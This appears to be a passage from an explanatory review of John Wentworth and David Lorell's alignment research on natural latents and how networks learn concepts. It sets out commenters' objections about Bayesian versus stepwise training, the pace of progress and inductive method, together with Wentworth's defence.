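- They may pick out the variables in a high-level law but not the law itself. For a gas, they might identify pressure, volume and temperature without giving the equation that connects them.
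- Given the summary, there is no efficient way to generate realistic detail. To fill in one small patch of a system, we first need a realistic boundary around it, and generating the boundary is a problem of the same kind.

The second problem is close to the reviewers' objection about encodings.

A commenter suggested that the answer to the first question might have more to do with people than with the world. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. Chemists measure or simulate the freezing point instead, and textbooks contain diagrams only for things that diagrams can explain. Another commenter thought rules of thumb might at least explain why it is −98°C rather than −108°C. If the first commenter is right, a theorem about physical systems alone won't explain the diagrams.

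Wentworth considered the mind-first side much less developed. Ideally, he would learn how networks store the structure of their environment without first knowing what that structure is. He thought **singular learning theory** was probably a necessary tool. The theory, which grew out of Bayesian statistics, is a mathematical account of learning in models where many different settings produce the same behaviour. He said it gives the right picture of learning but doesn't answer the central question.

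A commenter doubted the Bayesian picture of training, because a Bayesian learner considers every possible setting of the network at once, whereas real training moves in small steps from its current setting. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place. Training can find it only by luck, which takes roughly e^(1000c) steps, where c depends on the training method. If the network can instead learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, each chunk takes up to roughly e^(50c) steps. With c at 0.1, that is about 10⁴³ steps for the whole solution at once and 150 for a chunk of 50.

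The commenter hadn't worked this out rigorously, but there is a known example. The xor of an unknown subset of many bits is extremely hard for networks to learn, because getting part of the subset right doesn't improve the answer. If what a network learns depends on the order in which useful pieces become available, two networks in the same environment could fail to converge on the same concepts, even if those concepts would be best for both.

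### Objections to the pace and the method

The most direct criticism of progress came from a commenter on the 2025 update, who recalled Wentworth's estimate that he and Lorell needed to be three or four times as productive and didn't see progress that matched it. The commenter admitted to not having followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024. Another commenter asked how Wentworth's expectations about the time remaining had changed, and suggested that it might be about five years.

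The first commenter also thought the method was wrong. In the commenter's view, Wentworth and Lorell had leapt from a few cases to the most general principles, which Francis Bacon had warned scientists not to do. With natural latents, they treated a particular rigid object and a general kind, such as "tree", as the same sort of thing, although the difference is basic to the study of meaning in language. The commenter recommended studying particular words closely, then similar words, and generalising slowly.

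The definition can describe both cases, because the observables can be parts of one object or separate examples of a kind. But the observables must be chosen before the definition can be applied, and that choice is much of what the commenter wanted a theory to explain.

Another critic doubted that a general theory was possible, arguing that minds use many different structures to form concepts. The critic compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. The critic also guessed that 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts, and would have been surprised if the number were as low as 100. Someone who replied strongly disagreed and ranked Wentworth's writing on the philosophy of alignment third, behind that of Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, but wasn't sure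 that the mathematics was useful.

Wentworth defends his approach by arguing that engineering works well mainly where people already understand the theory, and that he can check his mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. Those checks are useful for gases and gears but provide much less evidence about words and values. He and Lorell learned very little from the image editor, which came closest to testing natural latents against human concepts.
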